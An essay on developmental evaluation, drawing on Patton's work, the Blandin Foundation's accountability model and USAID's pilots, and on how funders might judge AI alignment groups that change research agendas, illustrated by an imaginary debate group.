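# Developmental evaluation for alignment research organizations that change their agendas

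## What developmental evaluation is, and why changing research agendas are hard to judge

Developmental evaluation is a way to evaluate work that is still taking shape. An evaluator joins the team doing the work, gathers evidence as decisions come up, and reports back within days or weeks, while the team can still act on the findings. The American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton coined the term in the mid-1990s, as McDonald (2016) recounts in *Developmental evaluation*. Practitioners have used the approach mostly in social programmes such as youth work, anti-poverty campaigns and leadership training. It is much less clear whether it would suit AI alignment research groups, or whether it could give their funders the verdicts they need.

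AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable than the people checking them. Groups in the field usually organise themselves around a research agenda, which consists of a problem, a method, and reasons for expecting the results to make AI safer. A theory of change is a step-by-step account of those reasons, from the group's daily work to the effect it wants.

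Suppose a foundation gives eight researchers a two-year grant to work on debate, a method in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can catch errors the judge would miss alone. Their theory of change is that if debate helps judges reach correct answers, AI developers can train systems on those judgments even when nobody can check the systems' work directly. Two years later, the foundation's programme officer visits and finds that the group has stopped working on debate and is building software to monitor AI coding agents for signs of sabotage. The researchers explain that their judges did no better with debates than without them, and that monitoring now seemed more urgent.

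This is a pivot, a decision to replace a research agenda. Rewriting the judges' instructions would have been an improvement within the old agenda. The project failed by the standard of the grant proposal. But if the researchers' account is right, they did what good scientists should do and spent the second year of the grant on something better. The officer can't easily judge that account, because a group that had got bored, lost its one debate specialist, or followed a fashion could tell much the same story and sincerely believe it.

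Funders of other research face this too, but it is worse in alignment because the effect that matters is on AI systems that mostly do not exist yet, so the officer can only look at intermediate results. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on handing the field's work to AI systems, discusses evaluation as the first obstacle. Some work is easier to evaluate because experiments or formal methods can check its claims, while conceptual work has to be judged by weighing arguments. Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for measurable progress at all, since a new way of thinking about the problem may not be comparable with the old one on any metric.

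### Making a programme better and making it different

Michael Scriven introduced the two main terms in evaluation, formative and summative. Formative evaluation improves a programme and prepares it for a final test. Summative evaluation judges a programme's overall merit or worth, often to inform a funding decision. Guijt, Kusters and colleagues (2012) say in *Developmental Evaluation*, their write-up of a seminar Patton gave in the Netherlands, that the distinction mattered because evaluators had been making summative judgments too early. A new programme now commonly gets two or three years of formative work before a summative evaluation.

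The programme must then stay the same, because an evaluator can credit results to it only if each new group of participants gets the same thing. For the debate group, formative evaluation would mean trying different debate lengths and instructions, and summative evaluation would mean testing the finished procedure against unaided judges. Neither helps much with the question the group faced, which was whether to continue with debate.

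Patton (2010), in *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned*, borrows an analogy from the evaluator Bob Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative evaluation and the guests tasting it is summative evaluation. Patton adds an earlier stage, when the chef walks round the market looking at what is fresh and thinking about who is coming to dinner. Developmental evaluation starts at this stage, before the chef has decided what to cook.

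In *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*, Patton (2016) uses "improvement" to mean making a programme better and "development" to mean making it different. He says a team might need to develop because its surroundings have changed, it serves new people, it has learned something important, or somebody has thought of a new answer to a stubborn problem. One of his examples is a course that moves from the classroom to the internet, where the teachers have to change the content, the method and their criteria for success. A research group that pivots also has to change its criteria. If it moves from debate to sabotage monitoring, it can't assess the monitor by the accuracy of debate judges, and would instead measure how many attacks the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. The group needs a new rubric, a table stating what counts as poor, adequate and good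 on each criterion.

Patton connects this with an older distinction by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people correct their actions to get closer to a fixed goal, as a thermostat does. In double-loop learning, they also question the assumptions that produced the problem. Patton's example comes from the Walter Reed military hospital early in the Iraq War, where doctors were successfully saving wounded soldiers' sight. Instead of just continuing to improve their surgery, they asked why so many soldiers had eye injuries, and learned that the young men found their protective goggles too ugly to wear. The military switched to better-looking eyewear, and the injury rate dropped immediately.

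Improvements and pivots are harder to tell apart in research than these examples suggest. If the debate group replaces its human judges with AI judges, it could be doing either. A workable test is whether the group's theory of change, its account of how the work will make AI safer, stays the same. If it does, the group has improved its agenda; otherwise it has pivoted.

Patton sees two niches for developmental evaluation. The first is the period before a model exists, when people are exploring and have nothing stable to improve or test. This work can produce a model that then goes through the usual formative and summative evaluation. The second is work where staff and funders expect to keep adapting and never intend to settle on a model, as in the Minnesota leadership programme that gave Patton the idea. A funder should find out early which niche a group thinks it occupies, because only exploration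 can end in a verdict. Most alignment agendas look like exploration to both observers and insiders, because researchers are searching for a method, and if they find one, someone should test it rigorously.

### The eight principles

Patton drew up eight principles after reading a dozen case studies for a book he edited with Kate McKegg and Nan Wehipeihana. He was annoyed that many people who said they were doing developmental evaluation were not. How far each principle applies depends on the situation, but Patton wants to see all eight at work in some form before he calls an evaluation developmental. The explanations below follow Gamble, McKegg and Cabaj (2021), in *A Developmental Evaluation Companion*, and the examples come from the imaginary debate group.

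- Developmental purpose: the evaluator helps the team see what it is developing and what follows from that. *The evaluator traces how the debate agenda has changed since the proposal and which options each change closed off.*
- Evaluation rigor: the evaluator asks probing questions, questions assumptions and checks the data. *Did judges improve because of the debate, or because they spent longer on the question?*
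- Utilization focus: particular people will use the findings for a particular purpose. *The research lead must decide by March whether to hire a second debate specialist, so the evaluator works back from that date.*
- Innovation niche: the evaluation concerns what is new or adapted. *The evaluator studies the untried parts of the debate procedure and leaves the computing budget to the office manager.*
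- Complexity perspective: the evaluator expects surprises and changes the evaluation to match. *A new model argues far more persuasively than the last one, so the team reruns its judging experiment.*
- Systems thinking: the evaluator looks at relationships, differing perspectives and where the boundaries lie. *Engineers at an AI company tell the evaluator whether they would ever have time to run debates.*
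- Co-creation: the team and the evaluator develop the work and its evaluation together. *Before the experiment they agree on a stopping rule, a result that would lead the group to drop or review the agenda.*
- Timely feedback: findings arrive when the team needs them. *News of a failed experiment reaches the team on Thursday, ahead of Monday's planning meeting.*

A good research group would say it already does some of this, and Patton partly agrees. Guijt and colleagues report him saying that very good managers already practise developmental evaluation, while for bad ones it is just one more thing to manage. With an evaluator, the group also has someone whose job is to ask these questions and who has no favourite hypothesis to protect.

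Scientists will worry most about rigor. Patton prescribes no method and allows anything from interviews to fast randomised trials. Yet his 2010 chapter calls counterfactuals, comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, meaningless in complex settings. That claim is too strong for a research group, and his own examples do not support it. At the Dutch seminar he cited Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, which ran randomised trials on four versions of a message and kept changing the design as the race developed. The debate group can and should compare judges with and without debates, but Patton's objection does hold for the agenda as a whole, because the group cannot observe what would have happened without it.

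### How the evaluator works

*DE 201* (Dozois, Langlois and Blanchet-Cohen, 2010) gives the fullest description of a developmental evaluator's daily work. It is based on YouthScape, a three-year Canadian programme to involve young people in their communities, which had evaluators at six sites. These evaluators were embedded, meaning that they worked inside the team, attended its meetings and advised it. In a research group, an embedded evaluator would leave the scientific decisions to the researchers.

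The evaluator begins by reading documents, meeting people and gaining their trust, which can be slow. One YouthScape evaluator needed almost a year to get into the small circle where executives made the real decisions, which is nearly half the length of a two-year grant. The evaluator and the team also write a learning framework, about a page on what they need to watch and find out, instead of a list of fixed targets. After that, the evaluator does four things, all at once and repeatedly.

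The first is to orient the group, which largely means writing down its theory of change. An evaluator might ask each of the eight debate researchers separately how debate leads to safer AI, and compare the answers. Dozois and colleagues suggest rebuilding the theory from scratch now and then, because comparing the old and new versions reveals changes in people's thinking that small updates hide. They also warn that people who have committed to a model tend to see only the evidence for it, so the evaluator has to look for evidence against it.

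The evaluator also observes the team at work, because important decisions often happen outside formal meetings, over coffee or by email, and teams can drift without noticing. Guijt and colleagues retell Patton's story of a job-coaching programme for low-income men in Minneapolis. Some coaches gave bus passes to everyone and others made the men apply, so the programme brought in a uniform rule. When Patton asked the coaches what had changed in the past three months, they were surprised to find they had moved from a flexible way of working to a rule-bound one. A research group can drift in the same way, for example from testing whether debate works to polishing demonstrations of it.

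The evaluator and the team interpret the evidence together. They look for patterns and exceptions, ask what else could explain a result, and decide what to do about it. People are more likely to use findings they helped interpret, but a team that helps interpret its own results can also explain away the bad ones.

Finally, the evaluator helps the team adapt by asking a question, bringing in outside information, calling for a pause, or reminding people of what they said they would do. At four YouthScape sites, the steering committees were slowing the work down, and the evaluators helped the groups move to a looser structure. Gamble and colleagues caution that the evaluator is not the project manager, and that one who drifts into that job stops being an honest broker.

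They also expect the evaluator to document each major change with its rationale and evidence. A decision log does this by recording the date of each major choice, the evidence for it, the alternatives, and the result the team expected. Such a log would have helped the foundation's programme officer. An entry made on the day the group dropped debate would show what the researchers knew then, before anyone had reason to revise the account, though it would not prove that the choice was right.

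All this should happen in "real time", which for Patton normally means getting results to people in a day or two, and at most a couple of weeks, rather than in a quarterly report. Speed alone does not make an evaluation developmental. Police who use fresh crime figures to move officers between neighbourhoods are working in real time, but with a method they already have. If they set up a task force against a newly arrived gang and keep changing its approach as the gang reacts, they are developing a new method. In research, the time limit applies to the gap between having a result and discussing it, not to the length of the experiment.

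Gamble and colleagues include one case from university research, Grassland 2.0, an American project on grassland farming that brings together farmers, researchers and others. The evaluator Courtney Bolinson began leading its small evaluation team in 2019. Large projects like this tend to split into sub-projects whose leaders each publish their own papers. To prevent that, the group spent seven months drafting shared principles to guide its decisions, and Bolinson was the only constant participant throughout. The case suggests that an embedded evaluator can be useful among academics. But the group was only about to start checking whether its members followed the principles, and Bolinson doesn't describe the hard case for alignment, a decision to abandon a line of research.

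### Monitoring, action research and consulting

Monitoring, one of several familiar practices that resemble developmental evaluation, tracks progress on indicators chosen in advance. Patton calls it "fairly useless" for detecting unintended consequences and new developments. The debate group's quarterly count of experiments and papers could have looked good until the pivot. Monitoring data can still prompt a good question, such as why the number of debates suddenly fell, but someone has to investigate to answer it.

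Action research can use the same methods as developmental evaluation, but they differ in purpose. People usually do action research to solve a particular problem, such as patients missing follow-up appointments. If the group's judges keep dropping out, an action researcher might work out why, while a developmental evaluator would also ask whether the group should be using judges.

Management consulting is the field closest to developmental evaluation. Patton quotes Nathaniel Foote, a former management consultant, who puts evaluation for a third party at one end of a spectrum and consulting at the other. A third-party evaluator asks whether a well-defined programme works, whoever runs it, while a consultant asks only what the client should do next. Foote places developmental evaluation in the middle because the team and its work are too entangled to judge separately, and because the evaluator's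 job is to test and revise the team's picture of the system it wants to change.

That middle position is a problem for funders because an evaluator who has helped shape a project cannot also judge it independently, as Patton said at the Dutch seminar. He suggested pairing an insider who keeps the records with an outsider who audits them, and he wanted more outside checking the stronger a programme's claims were.

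### Where the approach fits

Patton calls the niche for developmental evaluation "small and demanding". With McKegg he set out the conditions for and against it at a workshop in Cameroon in 2014:

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| The situation is volatile and new things keep emerging | People cannot or will not give the time to take part and build trust |
| Factors interact in ways that defeat planning and prediction | Key stakeholders require a high degree of certainty |
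| The issue is new, or nobody knows a solution | People are not open to experiment and reflection |
| Several ways forward are possible, so the team has to explore | The organisation lacks the capacity to adapt |
| The problem is socially complex and needs collaboration between organisations | Key people are unwilling to fail or to hear bad news |
| The work is innovative and the team must learn as it goes | Management, staff and evaluators have poor relationships |
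| Outcomes are unknown, so vision and values drive the work | |

Alignment research easily fits most of the left-hand column. The problem has no known solution, several agendas compete, and a new generation of models can make a plan obsolete within months. Guijt and colleagues report that Patton's list of suitable fields includes research and development in science and technology.

The right-hand column shows where a particular group may fall short. Much of it concerns buy-in, the willingness of staff, leaders and funders to take part in an evaluation and act on it. Eight researchers with a deadline may resent an extra meeting. A founder who has built a reputation on one agenda may not want to hear that it is failing. Patton's other conditions for readiness include a funder who understands the approach, flexible budgets, and a willingness to take risks, not just talk about them.

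The warning about certainty is the most serious one for this field. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant can live with doubt, as it does with most of its grants, but an AI company deciding whether to rely on debate to check a powerful system should not. The company needs a summative test by people outside the group. Developmental evaluation is also a poor fit where a funder holds a group to indicators fixed at the start. Patton answers that learning can itself be a form of accountability, but a funder has to accept that before the work begins. He concedes, in his foreword to a guide from USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, that a large organisation's need to show results may limit how far an evaluation can follow whatever emerges.

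Staff and funders can both misuse developmental evaluation. Staff can treat it as an excuse not to plan, and Patton advises them to separate the parts of a project where they know enough to plan normally from the parts where they do not. The debate group could schedule its judging experiments in detail and still leave open what it would do afterwards. Funders sometimes agree to the approach without knowing what it involves, then demand a conventional summative report halfway through.

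A web search found no published developmental evaluation of an alignment research group. This is weak evidence that none has taken place, since developmental evaluators work largely through conversations and short memos, and a group could have employed one without publishing anything. Without a published evaluation, the evidence from alignment has to come from groups and funders that changed course and later explained why. The useful questions are what they knew at the time, how quickly they acted on it, and whether an outsider could have checked their reasons. People write such explanations after they know how things turned out, which tends to make a decision look better founded than it was. The explanations also can't show whether the researchers would have listened to an evaluator.

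## A Minnesota leadership programme that refused a final verdict

Developmental evaluation began halfway through a standard evaluation contract, as Patton recounts in his 2010 chapter. He had agreed to spend five years evaluating a programme that trained community leaders in small rural towns across Minnesota, with formative evaluation for the first two and a half years and summative evaluation for the rest.

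The first half went well. The staff wanted feedback and acted on it by recruiting more widely, adjusting activities, adding to the curriculum and, after follow-up interviews, starting new kinds of support for graduates. Then, in February, Patton told a team meeting that the improvements had to stop because the summative half needed a fixed programme.

The staff were aghast. They told Patton that they had learned so far that they needed to keep adapting. The internet was reaching rural Minnesota, immigrants were moving in, small towns were joining regional networks, and the programme wanted to reach more young people and Native Americans. The director proposed changing the contract and continuing with formative evaluation. When Patton asked when he would want the summative part, he said never, if it meant standardising the programme. Patton objected that the board would eventually have to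 decide whether to keep paying, and that outsiders were already asking whether the programme worked. The director asked whether evaluators had anything to offer besides those two kinds of evaluation. By his own account, Patton improvised the term "developmental evaluation", which he explained as the kind where you keep developing.

He doesn't date the meeting. In a later history of the approach, Patton dates his first article on it to 1992, a few years before the mid-1990s date that McDonald gives for the term.

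The staff had good reasons to refuse a final verdict, since their trainees and surroundings really were changing. They also had an obvious interest in avoiding one. A team afraid of a bad result could have cited the same changes, such as immigration and the internet, and a funder couldn't tell the difference from this story.

### Six years without a final report

Patton and two colleagues joined the team that designed the programme, alongside a sociologist, psychologists, adult educators, a communications specialist, training staff and a philanthropic funder. Over more than six years together, the team developed new approaches for immigrants, Native Americans, elected officials and people from distressed communities. It put more emphasis on regions as many small towns declined. Once several groups from the same town had completed the training, the staff had to work out how to connect them.

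The evaluators changed their design every year as new questions came up. They observed sessions, ran several surveys, interviewed people by telephone and in person, held focus groups, and wrote case studies of individuals and communities. They also analysed costs, worked on the programme's theory of change, and taught participants to evaluate projects in their own towns. They never did a summative evaluation or wrote a final report. When Patton published his account in 2010, the programme was still changing and using developmental evaluation.

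In his 2016 answers to common questions, Patton defends this freedom to change methods, saying that evaluators may drop survey questions that are no longer useful, add new ones, and even revise the baselines and benchmarks. That is sensible for a team deciding what to do next month. But comparing how much good the programme did in its first and sixth years would require at least a few measures that stayed the same, and Patton doesn't mention any.

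### What the foundation's board judged

The board still had to set a budget. Patton writes that it made "summative-type decisions" along the way, continuing the funding and sometimes approving a major change of direction and extra money for it. The director had promised periodic reports, and the evaluators supported the board's decisions by documenting what the staff had developed and the results.

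According to Patton, the board judged that the continuing development of the training was working, though there was no fixed model for it to judge. Funders often make judgments like this. A foundation that gives a scientist a five-year fellowship with no set project is betting on the scientist's ability to find good problems, but its selection committee will normally have read the scientist's earlier papers. To know that the training's development was working, the board would need more than evidence that the leadership team responded sensibly to new immigrants and new federal policies. It would also need some idea of whether graduates went on to do things for their towns that they would not otherwise have done.

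The evaluators interviewed graduates and studied communities, so the board probably saw some evidence of results, but Patton reports none of it. He gives no figure for how many graduates took on leadership roles and no example of a town that changed. He also mentions no occasion when the board cut the budget or turned down a proposed change, so it is hard to say whether the documentation could ever have led to a refusal. His is the only account, and it describes the origin of an approach he has promoted ever since.

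The design team included a funder, but Patton doesn't say whether that person came from the foundation whose board made the decisions. If so, the board had access to someone who knew the programme far better than any report could convey, but who had also helped design it.

### Accountability inside the organisation

Patton's early answer to funders was that they were looking for accountability in the wrong place. Traditional accountability is to authorities and funders. In a Nonprofit Quarterly article taken from *Getting to Maybe*, a 2006 book he wrote with Frances Westley and Brenda Zimmerman, he argued that the highest form of accountability for people driven by a vision of social change is internal. They keep asking whether they are living up to their vision, whether they are facing reality, and how they would know, because they want the answers.

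His example is Hope Community in Minneapolis. Deanna Foster and Mary Keefe had taken over a women's shelter on a block at the centre of a crack cocaine epidemic, and wanted to rebuild the neighbourhood around what they called a Children's Village. A donor they had approached sent a cheque for $500,000 before they had worked out a plan. One of them recalled sleeping at most two hours a night for three months, worrying about wasting it. They proceeded by trial and error. They bought a house and soon sold it, recovering their money and finding one of their best tenant leaders there. They tried running their own construction company and quickly learned its limits. Critics complained that they had no goals.

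This is a form of accountability, and a more demanding one than most grant reports. But Patton describes only how the two women learned. He doesn't say how many homes they went on to build or whether the families on the block were safer, and a donor deciding whether to give again would want to know both.

In his 2010 chapter, Patton repeats the argument almost word for word and adds that funders should join in the questioning. In a table contrasting traditional and developmental evaluation, he writes that funders "must buy into what gets developed and learned", which requires a great deal of trust.

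He has some evidence that people can be hard on themselves, but neither of his examples supports doing without results. In a 1994 talk summarised by the Harvard Family Research Project, he described directors of family support programmes who listed the outcomes they wanted, collected data on them, and were much tougher in analysing that data than an outside evaluator would have been. In the 2010 chapter he also draws on the management writer Jim Collins, who found that the leaders of companies that went from good to great combined faith in a vision with ruthless attention to facts. Collins could identify great companies only because he had a standard of greatness that did not depend on what their leaders thought of themselves.

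### The Blandin Foundation's three levels

By 2016 Patton was explaining accountability to funders differently, using a model from the Blandin Foundation, a private foundation in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, that works with rural communities.

Patton names neither the programme nor the foundation in the founding story. The funder may have been Blandin, which fits the description and sponsored its own leadership training (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2010). But Blandin's account of its model dates Patton's work on its assessments to 2013, about two decades after he first wrote about the approach, and does not mention the earlier case. Even if the two foundations are the same, the model does not show how the board in the founding story made its decisions.

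Blandin came to the model after some years of frustration with its annual assessments. The trustees commissioned these assessments of the foundation's work and impact in 2007, according to Annette, Fauth and Ahcan (2015), in *The Blandin Foundation*, and the results were long reports meant to cover everything. Fauth, who was the foundation's vice president, recalls in *What does it all add up to?* (2014) that the reports helped people understand how the foundation's activities fitted together, but that board and staff came to want something more elegant. In a session with Patton, he and other senior staff realised that they had been treating all their information as one kind. They sorted it into three levels and drew them as a mountain.

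Patton's joint report with the foundation, *Mountain of Accountability* (2014), gives each level its own questions and evidence. The right-hand column below applies them to the imaginary debate group.

| Level | Blandin's questions | Blandin's evidence | For the debate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound management | Did we do the work as planned and authorised? Did we meet basic quality standards? | Financial audits, investment returns, staff reviews, routine grantee reports, attendance figures, legal compliance | Accounts, staffing, a list of experiments completed |
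| 2. Impact and effectiveness | Do we have strong relationships with partners? Are we achieving the outcomes we intended? How are we using what we learn to be more effective? | Major programme evaluations, an external evaluation of the strategic plan, a synthesis of grantees' reports on impact, surveys of participants, grantees, board, employees and the public | Judges' accuracy with and without debates, and any use of the method by an AI developer |
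| 3. Learning and adaptation | How is the world changing, and how should we adapt? What would it mean to take our strategy seriously? How do our partners relate to each other? Do the foundation's parts make a coherent whole? | Reflective practice, developmental evaluation, strategic evaluation | The decision log, and the reasons for moving to sabotage monitoring |

Much of the evidence at the second level is opinion. Participants can enjoy a course that changes nothing, and grantees have an incentive to describe their own impact generously. Judgements at this level therefore have to rely mostly on the programme evaluations and the external review of the strategic plan. At the third level, Blandin lists activities but does not specify what kind of evidence to use, and none of its four questions is directly about whether anything improved.

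That would be a serious fault if the third level stood alone, but Fauth describes it as where board and staff use data from the two levels below to learn and adapt. In the report, they draw on programme evaluations for strategic reflection, and what they learn guides planning and daily management. Without these evaluations, a foundation would have little to reflect on except its accounts and impressions.

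There is little evidence about whether the model improved Blandin's decisions. In a post for other evaluators, Fauth and Ahcan write that the whole senior leadership team helped to develop it and uses it, and that trustees have set aside time for reflection based on it, which is a good sign of buy-in. But neither the post nor the joint report mentions a grant that the foundation ended or a programme that it changed as a result. Staff write on the Blandin Foundation's *Mountain of Accountability* web page that the model is "not a definitive statement on accountability".

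Blandin also had an easier task than a research group would. It was assessing itself for its own trustees and could commission whatever outside evaluation it wanted. A group of eight researchers reports to an outside funder's programme officer, and will find it much easier to write three pages about what it learned than to pay for an independent test of whether its method works.

### Learning in place of results

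A team can learn and adapt very well and still achieve nothing, and Patton himself gives much of the reason to worry about this. In the *Nonprofit Quarterly* article he insists that development is not necessarily improvement, and that changing something does not mean the old way was worse. He quotes Jean Gornick, executive director of Damiano, an organisation in Duluth, making the same point about her own work. If they are right, a funder cannot learn from even a perfectly honest record of changes whether a programme has got better, or whether it was any good in the first place.

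The same difficulty comes up when evaluators try to score adaptability directly. In the online teaching resource *Adaptation through Developmental Evaluation*, Patton lists criteria for programmes that need to survive in changing conditions, including awareness of new needs, capacity to adjust, and flexibility in the face of unexpected harm. Most of the criteria describe what an organisation can do. One criterion, adapting continuously to increase benefits and reduce harm, does concern results, but evaluators cannot apply it without first measuring the benefits and the harm.

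The resource also gives a scathing account of philanthropy, in which nonprofits repackage what they already do as innovation to win the next grant. They promise that the work will last, and foundations accept the promise while carefully avoiding any follow-up that would check it. Patton is criticizing the conventional demand for sustainability, but grantees could game a demand for learning just as easily. If a funder rewards adaptation, its grantees will report plenty of it. The debate group could describe much the same software as "scalable oversight" one year and "agent monitoring" the next, and present the new label as a lesson learned.

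Michael Scriven's work suggests a more basic problem with the founding story. He held that formative and summative evaluation are not intrinsically different types, a view that *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) takes up again. His point was general and not an attack on developmental evaluation. But if the difference lies mainly in how people use the findings, Patton gave the staff a false choice that February between freezing the programme and going without a verdict.

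The evaluators could have asked every group of graduates the same few questions each year, such as whether they were still active in a community project, and compared their answers with those of applicants who had not got a place. The staff could have kept changing the curriculum as they liked. Patton was right that someone copying the programme needs a fixed model, since this study would not have shown which version of the training worked. The board did not need a fixed model, because it only wanted to know whether the programme, with all its adapting, was worth the money.

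In reply to the general worry, Patton says he never meant developmental evaluation to replace the other kinds. In the 2010 chapter he denies any hostility to summative evaluation and says that each approach has its own purpose. His *Evaluation Flash Cards* (2014), made for the Otto Bremer Foundation, puts accountability, formative, summative and developmental evaluation on separate cards. In 2016 he called Blandin's second level "the arena of traditional program evaluation" and placed developmental evaluation at the third. So a funder who wants to know about results should commission a second-level evaluation.

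This is a reasonable reply, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement in *Nonprofit Quarterly* that the usual summative criteria, such as efficient attainment of goals and clear causes, were not appropriate or even meaningful for emergent social innovation. If that is true of a programme, sending its funder to the second level will not help. The Blandin model doesn't resolve this, because it divides the work mostly by size. Traditional evaluation covers particular projects and programmes, while developmental evaluation covers the whole organisation's strategy. The leadership programme was a single programme that never stopped changing, so it could fall under either.

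An alignment group fits the model better than the leadership programme did. Each agenda is a project with claims that can be tested, at least in part, while the choice between agendas is a matter of strategy. The foundation's programme officer can therefore ask separately whether the researchers had good reasons to move from debate to monitoring, which a decision log would help to answer, and what the debate work produced. On the second question, a research group has an advantage over a leadership course, because a sound experiment in which debate failed to help judges is a result that other groups can use. If the experiment was too small or careless for others to rely on, at most the group itself learned from it. If the group pivots twice more over the next four years without producing a finding that others rely on, the officer has good grounds to stop funding it, even if every pivot was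 well reasoned.

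## Three pilots at the US Agency for International Development

Between 2016 and 2019, USAID tried developmental evaluation on three of its own projects and paid researchers to follow what happened. These pilots are much better documented than the Minnesota programme, for which the only account comes from its evaluator.

A consortium called DEPA-MERL ran the pilots. Two of its members, Social Impact and Search for Common Ground, managed the evaluations, and the third, the William Davidson Institute at the University of Michigan, studied them. Esper, Fatehi and Baylor (2021), in *Developmental Evaluation in Theory versus Practice*, compare the three projects:

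- Family Care First, a network of nearly 60 organisations in Cambodia that wanted more children to grow up in families instead of orphanages (November 2016 to March 2018).
- The US Global Development Lab, an innovation hub at USAID's headquarters in Washington. Its teams promoted things like off-grid electricity and digital banking, and wanted to know what made others keep using them once the teams had moved on (March 2017 to December 2018).
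- The Bureau for Food Security, also in Washington, which wanted to improve its knowledge management, meaning how it stores, shares and uses what its staff learn (December 2018 to September 2019).

Each pilot had a full-time evaluator who worked alongside the staff, an administrator outside the team, and a contact at USAID. The administrator, sometimes several people, launched the evaluation, dealt with the funder and helped with technical work. The evaluator in Cambodia said it was useful to have someone pull him "out of the weeds once a week or so" and tell him when things were getting personal. This is a lot of staff for a research group. The imaginary debate group of eight would have to add one full-time person and part of another.

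DEPA-MERL considered several projects and took only these three as far as start-up. For each one, it asked whether the conditions suited developmental evaluation, whether another method would work better, and whether the key people were interested and ready. It then circulated a draft scope of work that set out the evaluation's purpose, how people would use it, and some likely questions. Project staff interviewed the leading candidates for evaluator. The pilots are a favourable test of developmental evaluation because the consortium had picked projects that looked ready.

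### How the Cambodian network changed its leadership

According to DEPA-MERL's *Developmental Evaluation Case Overview*, the Global Alliance for Children and Save the Children led Family Care First. The Global Alliance was supposed to raise private money, help members share knowledge, and develop a common system for measuring results. Save the Children managed the grants and gave technical help.

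DEPA-MERL's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot Family Care First in Cambodia* (2018) documents one finding from start to finish. At a workshop in Phnom Penh in January 2017, members and the evaluator agreed to ask first who was responsible for what and how well they were doing it. Over the next four months, 14 members from different organisations filled in an assessment of the network, and the evaluator interviewed 14 others. He also spent 235 hours in meetings, calls and workshops, and read emails between the lead partners.

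He concluded that people were confused about their roles and were duplicating work, and that the Global Alliance lacked the technical capacity for its part. In April he shared a private memo of options. In May he sent the partners a report recommending that Save the Children take over the Global Alliance's main duties in Cambodia. USAID discussed this with the leaders of both organisations, and on 30 October it restructured their awards along the lines he had suggested. Eight days later the Global Alliance announced that it was closing down worldwide. Nobody knows how much the evaluation contributed to the closure, though some people the researchers interviewed suspected that it had hastened the decision.

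In Cambodia, an embedded evaluator's documentation helped a funder take work away from one of its grantees. It was unclear from the Minnesota case whether such documentation could ever lead a funder to say no. The Cambodia example is relevant to the foundation's programme officer, who may need to make an equally unwelcome decision about the debate group.

USAID took five months to act on the report. One member complained that even a request for an extension had taken about six months to approve. Findings that arrive within days are of limited use to a funder who needs half a year to respond, and would be more useful to a research lead who can drop an experiment right away.

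Members had already noticed many of the problems. The evaluator documented them and brought them to people who could act. One interviewee said that the evaluator "made the necessary change happen sooner", which is a modest and believable claim. A research group might benefit in the same way if its junior members had doubted debate for months and nobody had written their doubts down.

But getting junior people to speak can be hard. At the January workshop, the evaluator asked people to vote on priorities where everyone could see each other's choices, and junior staff were uncomfortable voting differently from their bosses. Eight researchers voting openly on their founder's favourite agenda would have the same problem.

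It is also impossible to tell whether the new arrangement worked better for children. The Global Alliance had not built the network's common system for measuring results, and there was still none when the evaluation ended in March 2018. The evaluator could show that members were dissatisfied with how the network was run, but he had no agreed measure of whether it was getting more children into families.

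### How the researchers counted outcomes

To find out what the evaluations had achieved, the institute used outcome harvesting, in which researchers collect evidence of what has changed, then work backwards to see whether and how a project contributed. Every month the evaluator updated a log of important developments, and the researchers held an interview with the evaluator about it. At the end they asked other people involved whether the resulting descriptions were right. Across the three pilots they did more than 100 hours of interviews and collected 30 surveys.

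| | Cambodian network | Washington hub |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes found | 17 | 22 |
| Evaluator recorded a finding | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluator also promoted it | 3 | 5 |
| People used it | 11 | 14 |
| Positive effect in the short term | 11 | 17 |
| Mixed effect | 4 | 5 |
| Negative effect | 2 | 0 |

At both sites, just under two-thirds of the outcomes involved somebody using a finding, which is encouraging because many evaluation reports go unread. Some of the changes were small but sensible. In Cambodia, Save the Children moved the Khmer slides to the big central screen at meetings and the English ones to the smaller screens at the side. It also started holding meetings in the provinces, so that members there did not always have to travel to the capital.

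The totals are only partly informative because they depend on what evaluators count as an outcome and how finely they split events. DEPA-MERL's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation* (2018) lists all 17 Cambodian outcomes, including the evaluator's own report. Three others are steps towards the same reorganisation: leaders considered changing the governance structure, USAID cut back the Global Alliance's role, and USAID proposed a new structure.

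The label "negative" is misleading too. The two negative outcomes in Cambodia were the missing measurement system and strained relations between members, one of whom had pulled out of a joint proposal. The evaluator recorded these problems, and nobody suggests that he caused them. A funder therefore can't use the table to judge how often developmental evaluation does harm.

The researchers tried to check the evaluator's version by having eight people in Cambodia review 11 of the 17 outcomes. The reviewers fully agreed with six descriptions and partly agreed with five. Those five included the only three changes that the researchers had rated as large, which were the two decisions by USAID and the closure of the Global Alliance. The researchers then revised the wording, in one case to make clear that the evaluation had contributed to a change but was not its only cause. They treated the six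 outcomes that nobody reviewed as indirectly confirmed because these were connected to the reviewed ones, which is weak support.

The interviews may have encouraged agreement. The evaluator helped choose the interviewees, who received the descriptions in advance and then said how far they agreed. The script, printed in USAID's *A Study of the Family Care First in Cambodia Developmental Evaluation Annex*, describes the call as a chance to discuss changes that people had experienced "because of" the evaluation. It also includes good questions, such as whether the change would have happened anyway and what else had contributed, but the answers are still guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that they had no similar network without an evaluator for comparison.

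There is also some evidence that the evaluator and his colleagues in the network saw the obstacles to the evaluation differently. When the researchers asked about obstacles, the evaluator's skills were the third most often mentioned by his colleagues but ranked ninth in his own interviews.

For a funder, the biggest gap is that none of the 17 outcomes is a change in the number of children living in families. The outcome closest to children's lives concerned a case of sexually harmful behaviour that members felt the network had handled badly. The evaluator documented their concerns, and Save the Children drafted child-safeguarding policies for the whole network. The policies were worth drafting, but they protect children only if people follow them.

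Esper and colleagues deliberately left out this sort of question. They took their method from a framework with five criteria for judging how an evaluation theory works in practice, but dropped two, discernible impact and reproducibility, as irrelevant to developmental evaluation. A foundation deciding whether to pay for an evaluator would surely want to know about both.

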